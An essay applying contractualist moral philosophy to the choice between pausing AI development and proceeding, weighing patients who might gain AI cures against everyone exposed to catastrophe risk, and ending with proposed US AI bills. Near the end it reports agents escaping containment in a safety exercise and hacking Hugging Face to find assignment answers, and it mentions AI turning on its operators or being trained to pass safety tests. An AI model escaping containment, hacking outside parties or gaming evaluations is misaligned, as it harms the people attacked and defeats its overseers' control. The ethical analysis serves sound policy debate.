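A 10 percent risk of killing all 8.2 billion people amounts to 820 million expected deaths. At the current rate of about 62 million deaths a year, some 620 million people die in ten years. If AI would have averted 30 percent of those deaths, a ten-year pause would result in 186 million deaths, equal to the expected deaths from a catastrophe risk of about 2.3 percent. If AI would have averted all of them, the equivalent risk is about 7.6 percent. The Forecasting Research Institute's survey implied that rapid progress by 2050 would add 0.4 to 4 percentage points of risk, a range that includes 2.3 percent but is below 7.6 percent.

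Counting deaths treats losing ten years of life as equal to losing seventy. If the average pause victim would have lived another ten years and the average catastrophe victim another forty, the thresholds fall to about 0.6 and 1.9 percent. If AI would let survivors live for centuries, as Bostrom supposes, everyone who dies early loses a similar amount of life and the original thresholds are roughly right.

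A contractualist has another reason to distrust the figure of 820 million. It is only an average, like the fifty lives that Arthur's donation would save in Curran's example.

### Before or after the discount

Voorhoeve developed his view for cases where everyone knows what will happen. When a harm is uncertain, we also have to decide whether to judge a complaint's relevance before or after discounting it for the chance that the harm occurs. A catastrophe would cost the young adult his life, which is as serious as anything the patient could lose, but his chance of dying in one might be one in ten or one in a million.

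Steuwer finds problems either way, using variations on the case of Anne, a miner trapped underground. In *Desperate Rescue*, the rescuers have heard nothing from her for a long time, and there is only a tiny chance she is alive. The money for the rescue could instead relieve many people's moderate chronic pain. If we test relevance before discounting, Anne's possible death makes all that pain irrelevant, and the rescuers must go after her however slim the chance. A one in a billion risk of an AI catastrophe would similarly stop us from giving any weight to a painkiller that AI was almost certain to discover.

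If we instead tested relevance separately within each possible future, minor complaints could outweigh a life. In *Uncertain Rescue*, we can either save Anne, who is almost certainly alive, or cure a great many sore throats. In the unlikely future where she has already died, nothing competes with the sore throats, so they count as relevant, and enough of them outweigh her life even after we discount them heavily. The same reasoning could justify a pause that was nearly certain to result in a thousand patients' deaths, because in the few futures where AI would have cured nobody, nothing would compete with the small comforts that a pause would give billions of people.

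Testing after discounting avoids both results but fails in *Anonymous Rescue*. At most one of the 10,000 people on a sinking ship is still alive, nobody knows who, and there is about a 50 percent chance that all of them are dead. Each person's claim belongs to a different possible future, so we discount each by its probability, one in 20,000. The claims are then too weak to compete with a small benefit to a large crowd. If the ship held only one named person, with a 50 percent chance of being alive, we would have to attempt the rescue.

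The same method would treat AI's possible victims very unequally. Everyone killed in a catastrophe dies in the same future, so at a 10 percent risk each complaint keeps a tenth of its weight. The patients who would die because of a pause depend on which cures AI would have found, so they are spread across countless futures, each with a tiny probability, and their complaints almost vanish. Ex post discounting had the opposite bias, since it reduced the catastrophe victim's complaint to 5.0 and raised the unknown patient's to 16.2. Both methods are based on outcomes rather than each person's prospects, but they support opposite policies because they group the possible futures differently.

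One could reply that all the futures in which one passenger is alive are morally alike and should be treated as one. Steuwer answers that this no longer works if the passengers face different harms, such as death, paraplegia and the loss of a limb. He concludes that these failures strengthen the case for applying limited aggregation to people's prospects. The patients in a pause also face different harms, because they have different diseases and different amounts of life to lose.

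Lazar doubts that prospects are enough. He sets four requirements for any version of the view that deals with risk:

- If the harms are similarly serious, many low risks can outweigh one high risk.
- No number of headaches can outweigh a high risk of death.
- Enough headaches can outweigh a very low risk of death.
- People may sometimes keep taking very low risks for small benefits, even if someone is likely to die eventually.

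Limited aggregation based on prospects fails the first requirement. If Xavier has a 50 percent chance of dying and each of many other people has a one in ten million chance, their individual claims are too weak to count against his. We would have to save Xavier however many they were, even if a thousand of them were likely to die. The ex post version fails the last requirement, because over a long series of choices someone will almost certainly die, and that death outweighs any number of headaches. In Lazar's example, it would forbid driving to the shop for popcorn and chocolate.

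Dougherty (2013) argues in *Aggregation, Beneficence and Chance* that the two common judgments behind this problem are inconsistent. Most people think it is wrong to cure many headaches instead of saving a life, but acceptable to expose someone to a tiny risk of death to cure her headache. But if a doctor takes that risk with enough patients, one of them will probably die so that many headaches can be cured.

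Häggström's warning about repeated releases raises the same problem for AI products that each make life slightly easier but carry a tiny risk of killing everyone. Horton thinks the verdicts limited aggregation gives in cases with risk and several decisions are a serious objection to it. In *Aggregation and Reductio*, Wu (2021) replies that the same conflict arises without risk. Wu argues that limited aggregation conflicts with certain principles about sequences of choices, and that those principles are mistaken. This may save limited aggregation, but a regulator would still have to decide whether to assess AI systems one release at a time.

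Lazar's solution combines people's prospects with outcomes. He asks how much risk one person would have to bear to prevent a given amount of expected harm to others. If terrorists planned attacks on a subway station and an airport lounge, each of which would kill 100 people on average, each person at the station would face a lower risk because more people pass through it. Lazar thinks this would make little difference to how much danger a rescuer should accept, because the expected number of deaths is the same. But nobody has to accept a 90 percent risk of death to prevent headaches, however many there are.

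Under the final version of Lazar's principle, when both options threaten harms of the same order, we should choose the one with less total expected harm. If we applied this to AI, total deaths would count again, perhaps weighted by years of life, but small conveniences would still be excluded when the risk of death is high. However, Lazar states the principle for choices that endanger one group or another, and almost everyone alive could be a victim of either policy.

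Fried argues that many contractualist principles amount to aggregation, and that the rest would forbid nearly everything if applied to ordinary risks. Lazar offers his principle as an answer to her. His principle differs from ordinary aggregation for minor harms such as headaches, but when lives are at stake on both sides it gives the same answer as adding up the deaths, so her criticism seems about half right.

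### When a risk is too small to count

Limited aggregation lets some claims add up, but Curran (2022) argues in *Longtermism, Aggregation, and Catastrophic Risk* that the claims of the 100 million citizens in Arthur's choice are too weak to be added together against those of the ten dying patients.

Curran proposes a sacrifice test, under which a complaint about a lesser harm is relevant to a complaint about a greater one only if a person could permissibly refuse to bear the lesser harm to spare someone else the greater. In one example, Harry sees a child choking on a sweet across a road with poor visibility. No vehicles are in sight, but one could appear and kill him, though the chance is very small. Most people would say that he has to cross. If he can't permissibly refuse to take a tiny risk to save the child, then the citizens' complaints about their tiny risks aren't relevant to the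 patients' complaints about near-certain death. Curran adds that nobody would experience the sum of 100 million small changes in prospects, just as nobody experiences the combined annoyance of the World Cup viewers.

The main objection to this reasoning is that it would have us abandon statistical victims. Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, imagines a random lottery that will kill 800 of eight million New Yorkers. We can save either those 800 or Ted, a Californian who will otherwise certainly die. If we judge claims by people's prospects and treat small risks as irrelevant, we must save Ted and let the 800 die, because each New Yorker has only a one in ten thousand chance of dying. Francis calls this conclusion "surely false".

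Curran can avoid that conclusion by judging outcomes, because 800 people are certain to die in the lottery. But she thinks AI catastrophes are different, since Arthur doesn't expect to save anyone from one. Francis therefore also considers a correlated risk. All eight million New Yorkers have a one in ten thousand chance of dying together, so the expected number of deaths is again 800, while 100 Texans will certainly die unless we save them instead. The usual ex ante and ex post views both favour the Texans, and Francis argues that both are wrong.

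Francis's argument against the ex post view starts with a lottery that has 100 million possible numbers. Bill holds one ticket and will die if his number comes up. We can either cancel the lottery or prevent 99 million other people from each breaking a finger. Surely we may protect the fingers, since people accept similar risks when they drive someone to hospital. Now suppose 99 million people hold tickets, so there is a 99 percent chance that somebody dies. On the ex post view, the broken fingers become irrelevant. Yet Bill's risk hasn't changed, and nobody else's is greater. Francis objects that the relevance of a person's claim shouldn't depend on how many other people have claims like Bill's.

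He concludes that a small risk of death must remain relevant to certain death, so the New Yorkers' claims can add up and outweigh the Texans'. But if the fingers count against Bill's ticket, they also count in the larger lottery, where 99 million of them outweigh a death that is nearly certain to happen to somebody. People who adopted limited aggregation because of cases like Transmitter Room may not want to accept this result.

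In *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, Curran recognises that her view has an uncomfortable result. She describes a city of ten million people under a volcano that has a 0.05 percent chance of killing them all. A government can either remove the danger with an expensive engineering project or pay to save a patient called Donald. Her argument supports saving Donald, although governments seem obliged to protect cities from volcanoes.

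She replies that a government can justify a whole programme of such projects, because many projects in different places will almost certainly save someone eventually, even if each one will probably save nobody. She doubts that this works for measures that reduce catastrophic risks by tiny amounts, because an impractical number of them would be needed. The reply also doesn't cover measures that fall between those that will probably save nobody and those that are almost certain to save someone. A programme with a 70 percent chance of saving lives seems worth considering, but a complaint discounted by 30 percent is still weaker than that of one person facing certain death. Curran suggests that limited aggregation could help by letting many such complaints add up.

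So her argument depends on how much of the risk a decision removes. It is strongest for a donor like Arthur, whose money changes each person's chance of dying by one in two million. At one in 2,000, the risk in the volcano case, she already needs a special explanation. At one in a hundred, people would probably disagree about whether to blame Harry for staying on his side of the road. At one in ten, few would blame him, so the sacrifice test no longer excludes the healthy person's complaint.

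The patients in a pause are also unlike Arthur's, because most of them aren't certain to die without AI. This lowers the level of AI risk at which other people's complaints become relevant. The table uses Steuwer's factor of six again and assumes that everyone who dies loses the same number of years of life.

| Patient's chance of dying because of the pause | Complaints about AI risk count if the pause removes more than |
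| --- | --- |
| 100% | 16.7% |
| 30% | 5% |
| 4.6% | 0.8% |
| 0.6% | 0.1% |

The last two rows use the earlier examples of a patient waiting for one of ten drugs and a patient waiting for a single drug. Against the patient in the last row, even the sceptical forecasters' risk estimate of 0.12 percent would be just large enough to count if a pause removed all of that risk. Against someone certain to die because of the pause, the worried forecasters' estimate of 20 percent would count only if the pause removed most of the risk.

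Once the complaints on both sides are relevant, numbers usually favour the pause, because a catastrophe threatens everyone and only some people are waiting for a cure. But numbers could favour proceeding if AI would soon prevent most deaths, since nearly everyone who died during the pause would then have lost something because of it.

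## Imposing a risk and preventing a rescue

The comparison between the young adult and the patient gave a year of life lost to a catastrophe the same weight as a year lost to disease. Many people would think this unfair to the young adult. If an AI system kills him, it will be one that other people built and released, whereas nobody gave the patient her disease. Philosophers distinguish between doing harm and allowing it, and the common view is that doing harm is harder to justify.

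Hosein's *Doing, Allowing, and the State* illustrates this view with a classic case called *Driver*. Five people are drowning, and the only way to reach them in time is to drive over someone lying in the road with a broken leg. Most people think the driver must stop, even though five people will then die instead of one.

The philosopher James Rachels doubted that the distinction matters in itself. In his example, Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to do the same, but finds his cousin already unconscious under the water and watches him die. Jones seems just as bad as Smith. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* reports Warren Quinn's reply that the distinction concerns how much it takes to justify an act, and that unjustified acts of either kind can be equally bad. The police need weaker grounds than a neighbour does to enter your home without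 permission, but an unjustified police raid is no better than an unjustified break-in.

Contractualists have their own reason to accept the distinction. In a passage that Fried quotes, Scanlon says nobody could reasonably reject the idea that each person has a "special claim to and authority over" their own life and body. If a principle let others kill you whenever somebody else had slightly more to lose, you could never count on staying alive. A principle that sometimes lets others fail to rescue you leaves you exposed to accidents and disease, but it doesn't let them kill you because someone else has more to lose. The patient and the young adult have the same reason to want this protection.

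### What a government does when it pauses

A government that enforces a pause threatens to penalize people for continuing work that might lead to a cure, which is more than letting patients die. A government that lets development go ahead may have done nothing. If we look only at the government's conduct, the distinction between doing and allowing harm seems to count against the pause.

Some legal scholars deny that the distinction applies to governments. Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule argue that if each execution would deter 18 murders, a state without the death penalty would be as involved in those murders as it would be in an execution, since either policy consists of state actions. Hosein replies that murderers are responsible for murders, and that a state doesn't authorise something merely by failing to prohibit it. By his reasoning, a government that let companies build dangerous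 AI would not itself have killed the people who died as a result.

But the young adult's complaint can be about developers instead of the government. Contractualists test principles, and he can object to one that permits developers to release a system that might kill him. The philosopher Philippa Foot held that people do harm when they start the sequence of events that leads to it, and allow harm when they let an existing sequence continue. If an AI system escaped human control and killed everyone, its developers would have started the sequence. If terrorists misused the system, the developers would be more like someone who had carelessly supplied a weapon, and the young adult's complaint against them might be weaker.

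The patient can object to a principle that permits governments to stop those developers. Her complaint is harder to classify, because she dies of a disease whose cure the government blocked.

### Taking away the net

Jeff McMahan examined cases of this sort in *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid*. In one, a person jumps from a burning building and a firefighter puts a net underneath. If the jumper's enemy takes the net away, he kills the jumper, but if the firefighter moves it to catch two other people, he only lets the jumper die. Both remove the net, so the difference between killing and letting die can't be the difference between acting and doing nothing.

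Woollard explains in *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* that McMahan counts removing a barrier as allowing harm only if the person who removes it also provided it, and the barrier either needs further help from that person or is not yet in operation. Otherwise, he counts removing it as doing harm.

McMahan's rule concerns barriers that already exist, whereas a pause stops people from making one. But if we extend the rule to AI, whether a pause counts as allowing harm depends on who imposes it. A company that halts its own research allows harm, because it withholds aid that it was still preparing. The same is true of a government that cancels its own research grants. A government that forces a private company to stop fails the first condition, because it didn't provide the research, so it closely resembles the enemy with the net. If two patients died because of equally long delays, the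 one whose government had forced a company to stop would have the stronger complaint.

The enemy's malice may affect how we classify what he does, so Woollard gives a case without it. Suppose someone needs a net to save his wife from another fire. He may move his own net from under the jumper, but he may not take a net that belongs to the jumper, although his motive is the same. This supports McMahan's view that it matters whose help it is. But neither the patient nor the government owns a drug that nobody has discovered.

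Matthew Hanser puts these cases in a separate category, which he calls preventing people from being saved. He regards it as a way of doing harm, but thinks it is usually no worse than letting someone die. He thinks it is worse if whoever prevents the rescue doesn't own the resources the victim needs, and a government doesn't own a private laboratory's computers. Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland also use a third category, enabling harm. They think people must sacrifice more to avoid doing harm than to avoid enabling it, and more to avoid enabling it than to avoid merely allowing it.

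Hanser adds that a person prevents a rescue only if the rescue was actually on its way. That is the case for only a few of the patients who die during a pause. But a patient's ex ante complaint is already discounted for the chance that no rescue was on its way, and discounting it again would be a mistake.

### A rescue that endangers other people

The firefighter's net threatens nobody, but AI might kill people who never needed a cure. Adding a police officer to *Driver* shows why this matters. She parks across the road to protect the injured man, and the five swimmers drown. She has prevented a rescue that somebody else was willing to carry out, so under McMahan's rule she resembles the enemy with the net. Yet she seems to have done nothing wrong. The driver wasn't permitted to save the swimmers in that way, so they had no claim on him to do so.

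A special duty to the swimmers wouldn't change this. Hosein supposes that the driver gave a villain the harpoon that sank the swimmers' raft. The driver then has an especially strong duty to save them, but he still may not run over the man in the road. Similarly, a government that had neglected medical research for years would owe its patients a great deal, but it couldn't make up for the neglect by letting companies endanger everyone else.

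But the driver is certain to kill the injured man, whereas an AI developer would only risk killing people. People sometimes have to accept a very small risk for the sake of a rescue, as in Steuwer's case of the ambulance that might skid. Somewhere between that risk and certainty, a person in danger loses her claim to the rescue. Where she loses it depends on how her complaint compares with the complaints of the people the rescue endangers, so showing that the rescue is dangerous isn't enough. The government may block the cure, as the officer blocked the road, if their complaints are stronger, but it wrongs her by blocking it if hers is stronger.

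The patient can also say that a pause prevents her from helping herself. Hosein imagines an attacker coming at him with a baseball bat. He could parry it with a cricket bat, but you tie his hands, so you are complicit when his legs are broken. States also restrict the use of force in self-defence, and Hosein thinks this is permissible because the restrictions make each citizen safer. A pause doesn't make the patient safer, since she loses 4.66 expected years. A government could reply that she has benefited all her life from rules that stop other people doing dangerous things. This is a reasonable answer to a seventy-year-old, but a sick child has benefited much less.

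### Lockdowns and delayed cancer treatment

During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments restricted millions of people to protect others, and some patients died because the restrictions delayed their treatment. *Costa, cancer and coronavirus* (John and Curran 2021) gives a contractualist account of when such restrictions were permissible. It begins with students at Manchester Metropolitan University, who in September 2020 could not leave their accommodation even though the virus posed little danger to most of them.

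John and Curran reject cost-benefit analysis partly because it treats people who spread a disease like people who merely catch it. They compare the lockdown with a law that forces every woman between 50 and 70 to have regular breast cancer screening. Even if screening were good for each woman, the law would seem wrong, because a woman who skips screening endangers nobody else. A student who goes out during the lockdown could infect somebody, so others may restrain him, as they may restrain someone waving a knife around.

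In a pandemic, almost anyone might infect others. John and Curran therefore start from a strict lockdown for everyone and ask which groups can justify an exception. Schoolchildren, for instance, could propose that schools reopen. If nobody has a stronger complaint against reopening than the children have against staying at home, the schools should reopen. If AI developers endanger everyone, applying the same method would mean starting from a pause, and the patient would have to justify lifting it.

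However, starting there doesn't reduce the weight of her complaint. When John and Curran discuss delayed cancer diagnosis, they compare an older person's risk of dying from the virus with a potential cancer patient's risk of dying because of the lockdown. They don't give the first death extra weight for having been caused by another person. They then apply limited aggregation. In their example, ending the lockdown leaves a million older people with complaints of strength 0.4, and continuing it leaves 500,000 cancer patients with complaints of strength 0.7. The totals are 400,000 and 350,000, so the lockdown should continue.

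The cancer patients' complaints concerned actual delays in care. *Delayed Diagnosis and Treatment of Cancer Patients During the COVID-19 Pandemic* reports that in Henan, China, hospital admissions for cancer fell sharply at the start of the lockdown, among patients of different ages and diagnoses. A moderate delay makes little difference to someone with a low-risk skin cancer but can be very serious for someone with lung or pancreatic cancer.

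In one respect these patients had a stronger complaint than someone waiting for AI to produce a cure, since their treatments already existed and hospitals had been providing them. But they also benefited from the lockdown, because the virus could kill them too. A patient with two years to live gains much less from a pause in AI. She also endangers no one, while a cancer patient travelling to hospital in 2020 might have infected someone on the way. Self-defence can explain why a government may stop AI developers, but not why the patient should bear the burden.

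Kugelberg (2021), in *Values for victims and vectors of disease*, agrees that contractualism is better than cost-benefit analysis here, but objects that John and Curran overlook what Scanlon calls the value of choice. People have reason to want what happens to them to depend on their own decisions, and Scanlon used this idea to work out when a state may stop people from making choices that harm themselves or others. The patient can appeal to it because a pause prevents her from choosing a dangerous chance of a cure, and the young adult can appeal to it because proceeding exposes him to that danger without his choosing it.

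### Dying patients and unapproved drugs

Dying patients have argued in court that the government was keeping potentially life-saving drugs from them. In the D.C. Circuit case *Abigail Alliance for Better Access to Developmental Drugs v. von Eschenbach* (2007), they claimed a constitutional right to drugs that had passed limited safety trials but that nobody had yet proved safe and effective. According to FDA Law Blog's *D.C. Circuit Court Rules in Abigail Alliance Case* (2007), the patients lost in a district court in 2004, then won before a divided appeals panel in May 2006. In August 2007 the full appeals court ruled against them by eight votes to two.

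The majority held that no such right was "deeply rooted in this Nation's history and tradition" (The Volokh Conspiracy, *No Constitutional Right to Drugs*). The two dissenters thought the case concerned "a right to save one's life" (SCOTUSblog). The Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal (CertPool).

The court decided only what the Constitution requires. If the government may constitutionally withhold an existing drug from someone who is dying, it may presumably also delay one that nobody has found. But the patients could have had a good moral complaint without a constitutional right, so the ruling does not settle the patient's complaint against a pause.

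A more important difference is who would have borne the risk. According to InsureReinsure, the court accepted that the government had a legitimate interest in protecting patients, "including the terminally ill", from potentially unsafe drugs. The FDA was protecting these patients from a risk to their own lives that they wanted to take, whereas a pause protects other people from a risk they may not want. Someone could therefore think the two dissenters were right and still support a pause, for the same reason that John and Curran oppose compulsory screening but defend some lockdowns.

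The patients' prospects were also worse than the phrase "life-saving drugs" suggests. By the FDA success rates given earlier, only about 8 to 10 percent of the drugs that get through phase 1 also pass phases 2 and 3, so a patient who won early access would usually have taken a drug that didn't work well enough or wasn't safe enough. Counting deaths from slow approval by adding up the people who died waiting for drugs that later succeeded is therefore misleading, because it doesn't subtract the people whom faster access would have exposed to drugs that failed. A count of deaths from an AI pause needs the same correction, except that the most serious AI failure could kill people who had never asked for AI.

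### A right that would forbid driving

If the young adult has a strict right not to be exposed to a risk of death, he can stop AI development, but he can also stop everyone else from driving. Ex post contractualists face the same problem with air travel. Fried asks how many people would volunteer for certain death so that others could avoid chicken pox or have a new bridge to ease traffic. Almost nobody would, so anyone who could foresee that a building project would kill her could reject the principle that permits it.

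The distinction between doing and allowing harm can lead to an even stranger kind of paralysis. Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill point out that almost everything we do has unforeseeable effects in the distant future, some of them harmful. A short drive changes who meets whom, and may eventually lead to somebody's death. If doing harm is much harder to justify than allowing it, perhaps we should do as little as possible. Charlotte Unruh replies that doing harm is harder to justify only when it increases someone's ex ante risk of harm. On the available evidence, a drive is as likely to prevent a distant death as to cause one, so it doesn't increase any future person's ex ante risk.

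Unruh's reply doesn't cover a pedestrian the driver passes, because the drive does raise the pedestrian's risk. John and Curran suggest that driving is permissible because a general practice of driving is in everyone's interest ex ante. Even a pedestrian who never drives relies on ambulances and deliveries. James, in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope*, adds that one careful driver may ignore the tiny risk of killing someone on a trip to the shop, but a regulator who can see the effect of thousands of trips may have to take that risk into account.

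Together, these replies support a weaker but more plausible right for the young adult than the strict one. He can object to a practice that endangers him if it makes his prospects worse than they would be without it. This right allows driving but rules out some launches of dangerous AI systems, since launching now instead of later can worsen a healthy 30-year-old's prospects even if success would bring centuries of life.

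Fried thinks that judging practices by people's prospects brings contractualists back to adding up burdens and benefits. If everyone faces similar risks and benefits, the principle that is best for each person will also produce the greatest total benefit. She grants that this fails when people know in advance that their risks are unequal, but she thinks such cases are rare when the harm is bodily. AI is probably one of these cases, because people can tell a lot from their age and health about whether a delay would help them.

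Driving might also be permissible because injured people can receive compensation, which Endörfer requires for air travel. But an AI catastrophe might leave nobody to pay or receive compensation, so developers can't justify the risk by promising it.

A strict right against having a risk of death imposed on you could also lead to the same deadlock as giving everyone a veto. If preventing a rescue harms the people who would have been rescued, a pause imposes a risk of death on patients, just as proceeding imposes one on everybody, so the right would forbid both.

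### How much heavier an imposed death would have to be

The alternative is to give an imposed death some extra weight instead of treating it as forbidden. In the example of the patient and the young adult, let *k* be the number of times more that a year counts when a catastrophe takes it than when a pause does. His complaint against proceeding becomes 50*kp*. Hers against the pause becomes 5.4(1 − *p*) − 2*kp*, because a catastrophe would also take her last two years. The complaints are equal when

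*k* = 5.4(1 − *p*) / 52*p*.

At a 10 percent risk, the young adult's complaint is already stronger, so it needs no extra weight. The table gives the extra weight it would need at lower risks, and in the comparisons at a 10 percent risk that favoured proceeding.

| Comparison | Weight needed to favour a pause |
| --- | --- |
| Ex ante, 8% risk | 1.2 |
| Ex ante, 5% risk | 2.0 |
| Ex ante, 2% risk | 5.1 |
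| Ex ante, 1% risk | 10.3 |
| 10% risk, cure settled by a gene | 3.1 |
| 10% risk, ex post discounting, many separate cures | 3.2 |
| 10% risk, 1,400-year lives, 30-year-old against 80-year-old | 3.9 |

Anyone who thinks the distinction matters at all can easily accept a weight of 1.2. McMahan begins to have doubts at about 2. In a passage quoted in the collection *doing and allowing*, he considers a choice between killing one person to save two and letting the two die. He finds it hard to believe that how someone acts on a single occasion could matter more than a whole human life. If it can't, killing someone is at most twice as hard to justify as letting someone die, and the break-even risk in the example falls from 9.4 percent to no lower than 4.9 percent.

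In *Driver*, the driver may not kill one person to save five. A contractualist who compares people one at a time can infer from this only that the weight is above one, not that it is above five, because the man in the road and each swimmer have the same thing to lose, a life. A better test varies how much each person has to lose. Suppose the man in the road has ten years left and the only swimmer is a child with seventy. Most people would probably still forbid the driver to run the man over, which implies a weight of more than seven. With a weight of seven, the young adult's complaint would be stronger at any risk above about 1.5 percent.

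Readers who trust this judgment about the road will find McMahan's limit too low, while those who share his doubt will think the judgment needs a different explanation. Either way, these weights compare killing someone with letting someone die, and a government that enforces a pause does more than let the patient die. On Barry and Øverland's view, her complaint should therefore get some of the extra weight too. If preventing a rescue counts twice as much as letting someone die, and killing counts three times as much, then *k* is only 1.5 and the break-even risk is about 6.5 percent.

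## Whether a third policy leaves weaker complaints

The comparison between the patient and the young adult has so far covered only two policies, full speed and a ten-year pause. Governments have other options, and contractualists have to consider them. Endörfer calls one of Scanlon's rules the "greater burden principle": it is unreasonable to reject a principle because it burdens you if *every* alternative would burden someone else much more. The rule therefore doesn't rule out your objection if even one alternative would avoid burdening anyone else much more. A government can't justify a ten-year pause to the patient just because full speed would be worse for the young adult, if another policy would protect him and leave her some chance of a cure.

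The alternative has to be feasible. A policy that delivered every cure next year at no risk would leave nobody with a complaint, but no government can adopt it, so the patient can't object that her government didn't.

### Between full speed and a full stop

A government could pause general AI but exempt specialised medical systems. It could let development continue, then pause for a year just before deployment. It could pause until AI systems pass specified safety tests, or it could proceed without a pause under strict safety standards.

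To compare these, suppose each policy affects only the chance *r* of an early catastrophe and the patient's chance *s* of a cure if there is no catastrophe. As before, she has two years left without a cure and twenty with one, so she can expect (1 − *r*)(2 + 18*s*) years. The young adult can expect 50(1 − *r*) years. Each complaint in the table is the number of expected years a person loses compared with their best policy, which is full speed for the patient and the ten-year pause for the young adult. The percentages are invented.

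| Policy | Catastrophe | Cure | Patient's complaint | Young adult's complaint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full speed | 10% | 30% | 0 | 5.0 |
| Ten-year pause | 0% | 0% | 4.66 | 0 |
| Pause with a medical exemption | 1% | 15% | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| One-year pause before deployment | 4% | 20% | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| Pause until tests are passed | 1% | 10% | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| Strict standards, no pause | 5% | 27% | 0.1 | 2.5 |

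The strongest complaint is between 2.0 and 2.9 under each of the four compromises, compared with 4.66 and 5.0 under the two extremes. The order among the compromises means little, because slightly different guesses would change it, but their advantage over the extremes is less sensitive to them. Even standards that cut the risk only from 10 to 9 percent would leave the young adult with a complaint of 4.5, which is weaker than the patient's complaint against a ten-year pause. But if full speed carried a 20 percent risk, standards would have to cut it to about 8.5 percent to do better than that pause.

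These results are ex ante. Under ex post discounting, the compromises do much worse if there are many patients and their cures succeed or fail separately. A medical exemption might save half of the people who would otherwise die because of the pause, but somebody in the other half would almost certainly have lived at full speed. The strongest complaint against the pause is therefore still about 16.2 years. The same is true of strict standards if they deprive even a few patients of their cures. Someone who discounts ex post would reject all four compromises and choose full speed, where the strongest complaint is 5.0. It is hard to believe that halving the number of victims makes a policy no easier to justify.

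### How much a medical exemption would keep

If specialised AI preserves a share *f* of the patient's chance of a cure and adds no risk, her complaint against the pause is 4.66 − 5.4*f*. Her complaint disappears when the share reaches 86 percent. The share doesn't have to reach 100 percent because the pause also removes a 10 percent chance that she loses her last two years.

Specialised AI systems have a respectable record. The lung drug rentosertib had promising trial results in 2025, and China approved the COVID drug mprosevir in 2026. The AI tools behind both drugs did particular jobs in biology and chemistry. Developing the drugs did not require a system that could match people at most other work.

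But Bostrom expects far more from superintelligence than another lung drug. He imagines doctors regrowing the neurons that Alzheimer's patients have lost, and destroying every cell of a tumour without the side effects of chemotherapy. Specialised AI has done nothing comparable so far. Choosing a molecule is also only one part of medical research. Researchers first have to work out what causes a disease, which can mean connecting findings from several fields, and a system with broad abilities might be much better at that. Ding Sheng's complaint that AI produces more molecules without lowering the failure rate in later trials supports this side too, because it suggests that existing tools speed up a step that wasn't the main obstacle.

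Both sides can be right about different patients. An exemption might preserve almost all the chances of someone with two years to live, who won't live long enough to benefit from newly discovered drugs anyway. A forty-year-old who will develop Alzheimer's in the 2050s could still lose a great deal. The exemption may be worth almost nothing to an eighty-year-old who hopes to live for centuries, because her hopes depend on the kind of system the pause would stop.

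The exemption also needs a boundary, because if it covered any system with a medical purpose, a company could train a general model and call it a research assistant for hospitals. Exempting only systems with narrow abilities would be easier to enforce, but a narrow system that can design medicines may also be able to design poisons, which is why the table still includes a 1 percent risk.

### Pausing late, or until a test is passed

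The short pause before deployment comes from Bostrom's timing models, in which safety research goes fastest once researchers have the finished system to study. This pause delays cures by months instead of years, so the patient's complaint against it is fairly weak.

Its weakness is that there may be no clear moment before deployment. Bostrom himself notes that superintelligence might arrive through many small advances and gradual use across the economy, with no single launch. An AI system can also do damage before its developer releases it. *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (Axios, 2026) reports that more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the company Hugging Face to find answers for their assignment. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a growing fear that AI will soon be able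 to train a more powerful successor without human help. This could happen entirely inside a company. A short pause therefore protects the young adult only if it begins before the company starts using the system internally.

A pause that lasts until systems pass safety tests has no fixed length. The patient benefits if they pass quickly, and the government can tell her what she is waiting for. But the length of the pause and the protection it gives depend largely on the choice of tests. Nobody knows how to prove that a very capable system will never turn against its operators, so systems might never pass a test that required proof. An easier test might end the pause early and give the young adult little protection, especially if developers could train their systems to do well on it.

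### What the American bills would stop

Members of Congress have proposed several bills that resemble these policies. None is law.

The most restrictive is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced on September 3, 2026. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a press release from Sanders's office, it would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had clear rules and a process for reviewing models. Axios reported on the day of the announcement that it was unclear how much support the bill would attract.

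In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of their bill, Sanders and Casar define "superintelligence" broadly. The term covers any system that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. It also covers systems that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Some of today's best general models might qualify. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

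The permanent ban would not cover a drug-design model that does nothing outside chemistry, but the temporary pause might, since the summary contains no medical exemption and doesn't define "advanced AI". Patients who need only better drugs might therefore lose a few years of progress, while those who hope for the rejuvenation treatments Bostrom describes might never get them.

The SAFE AI Act is closer to proceeding under strict standards. Its sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, published an outline on November 19. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Representative Sara Jacobs's office, promises civil penalties and "targeted emergency authority to stop dangerous models". A discussion draft followed. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) consider the bill the strongest of the three frontier AI bills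 they compare. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal or public deployment. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

The draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep people meaningfully in charge. Hashim and colleagues think the center could use this power to ban fully automated AI research, so the law could lead to something like a pause even though it doesn't include one.

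Most of the draft's measures would start only after 18 months, so if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would take effect in July 2028. Some of the people Hashim and colleagues describe expect AI to begin training its own successors by the summer of 2027. The Commerce Secretary's emergency powers would apply almost immediately, but they would help the young adult only if somebody noticed the danger in time.

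Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. It would require developers to get a licence before releasing an advanced model, and independent organisations would check the models. For the patient, waiting three months for a licence is a minor delay, but if the licence never comes, the model is permanently banned. For the young adult, much depends on how well licensing controls what companies do with a model before applying to release it.

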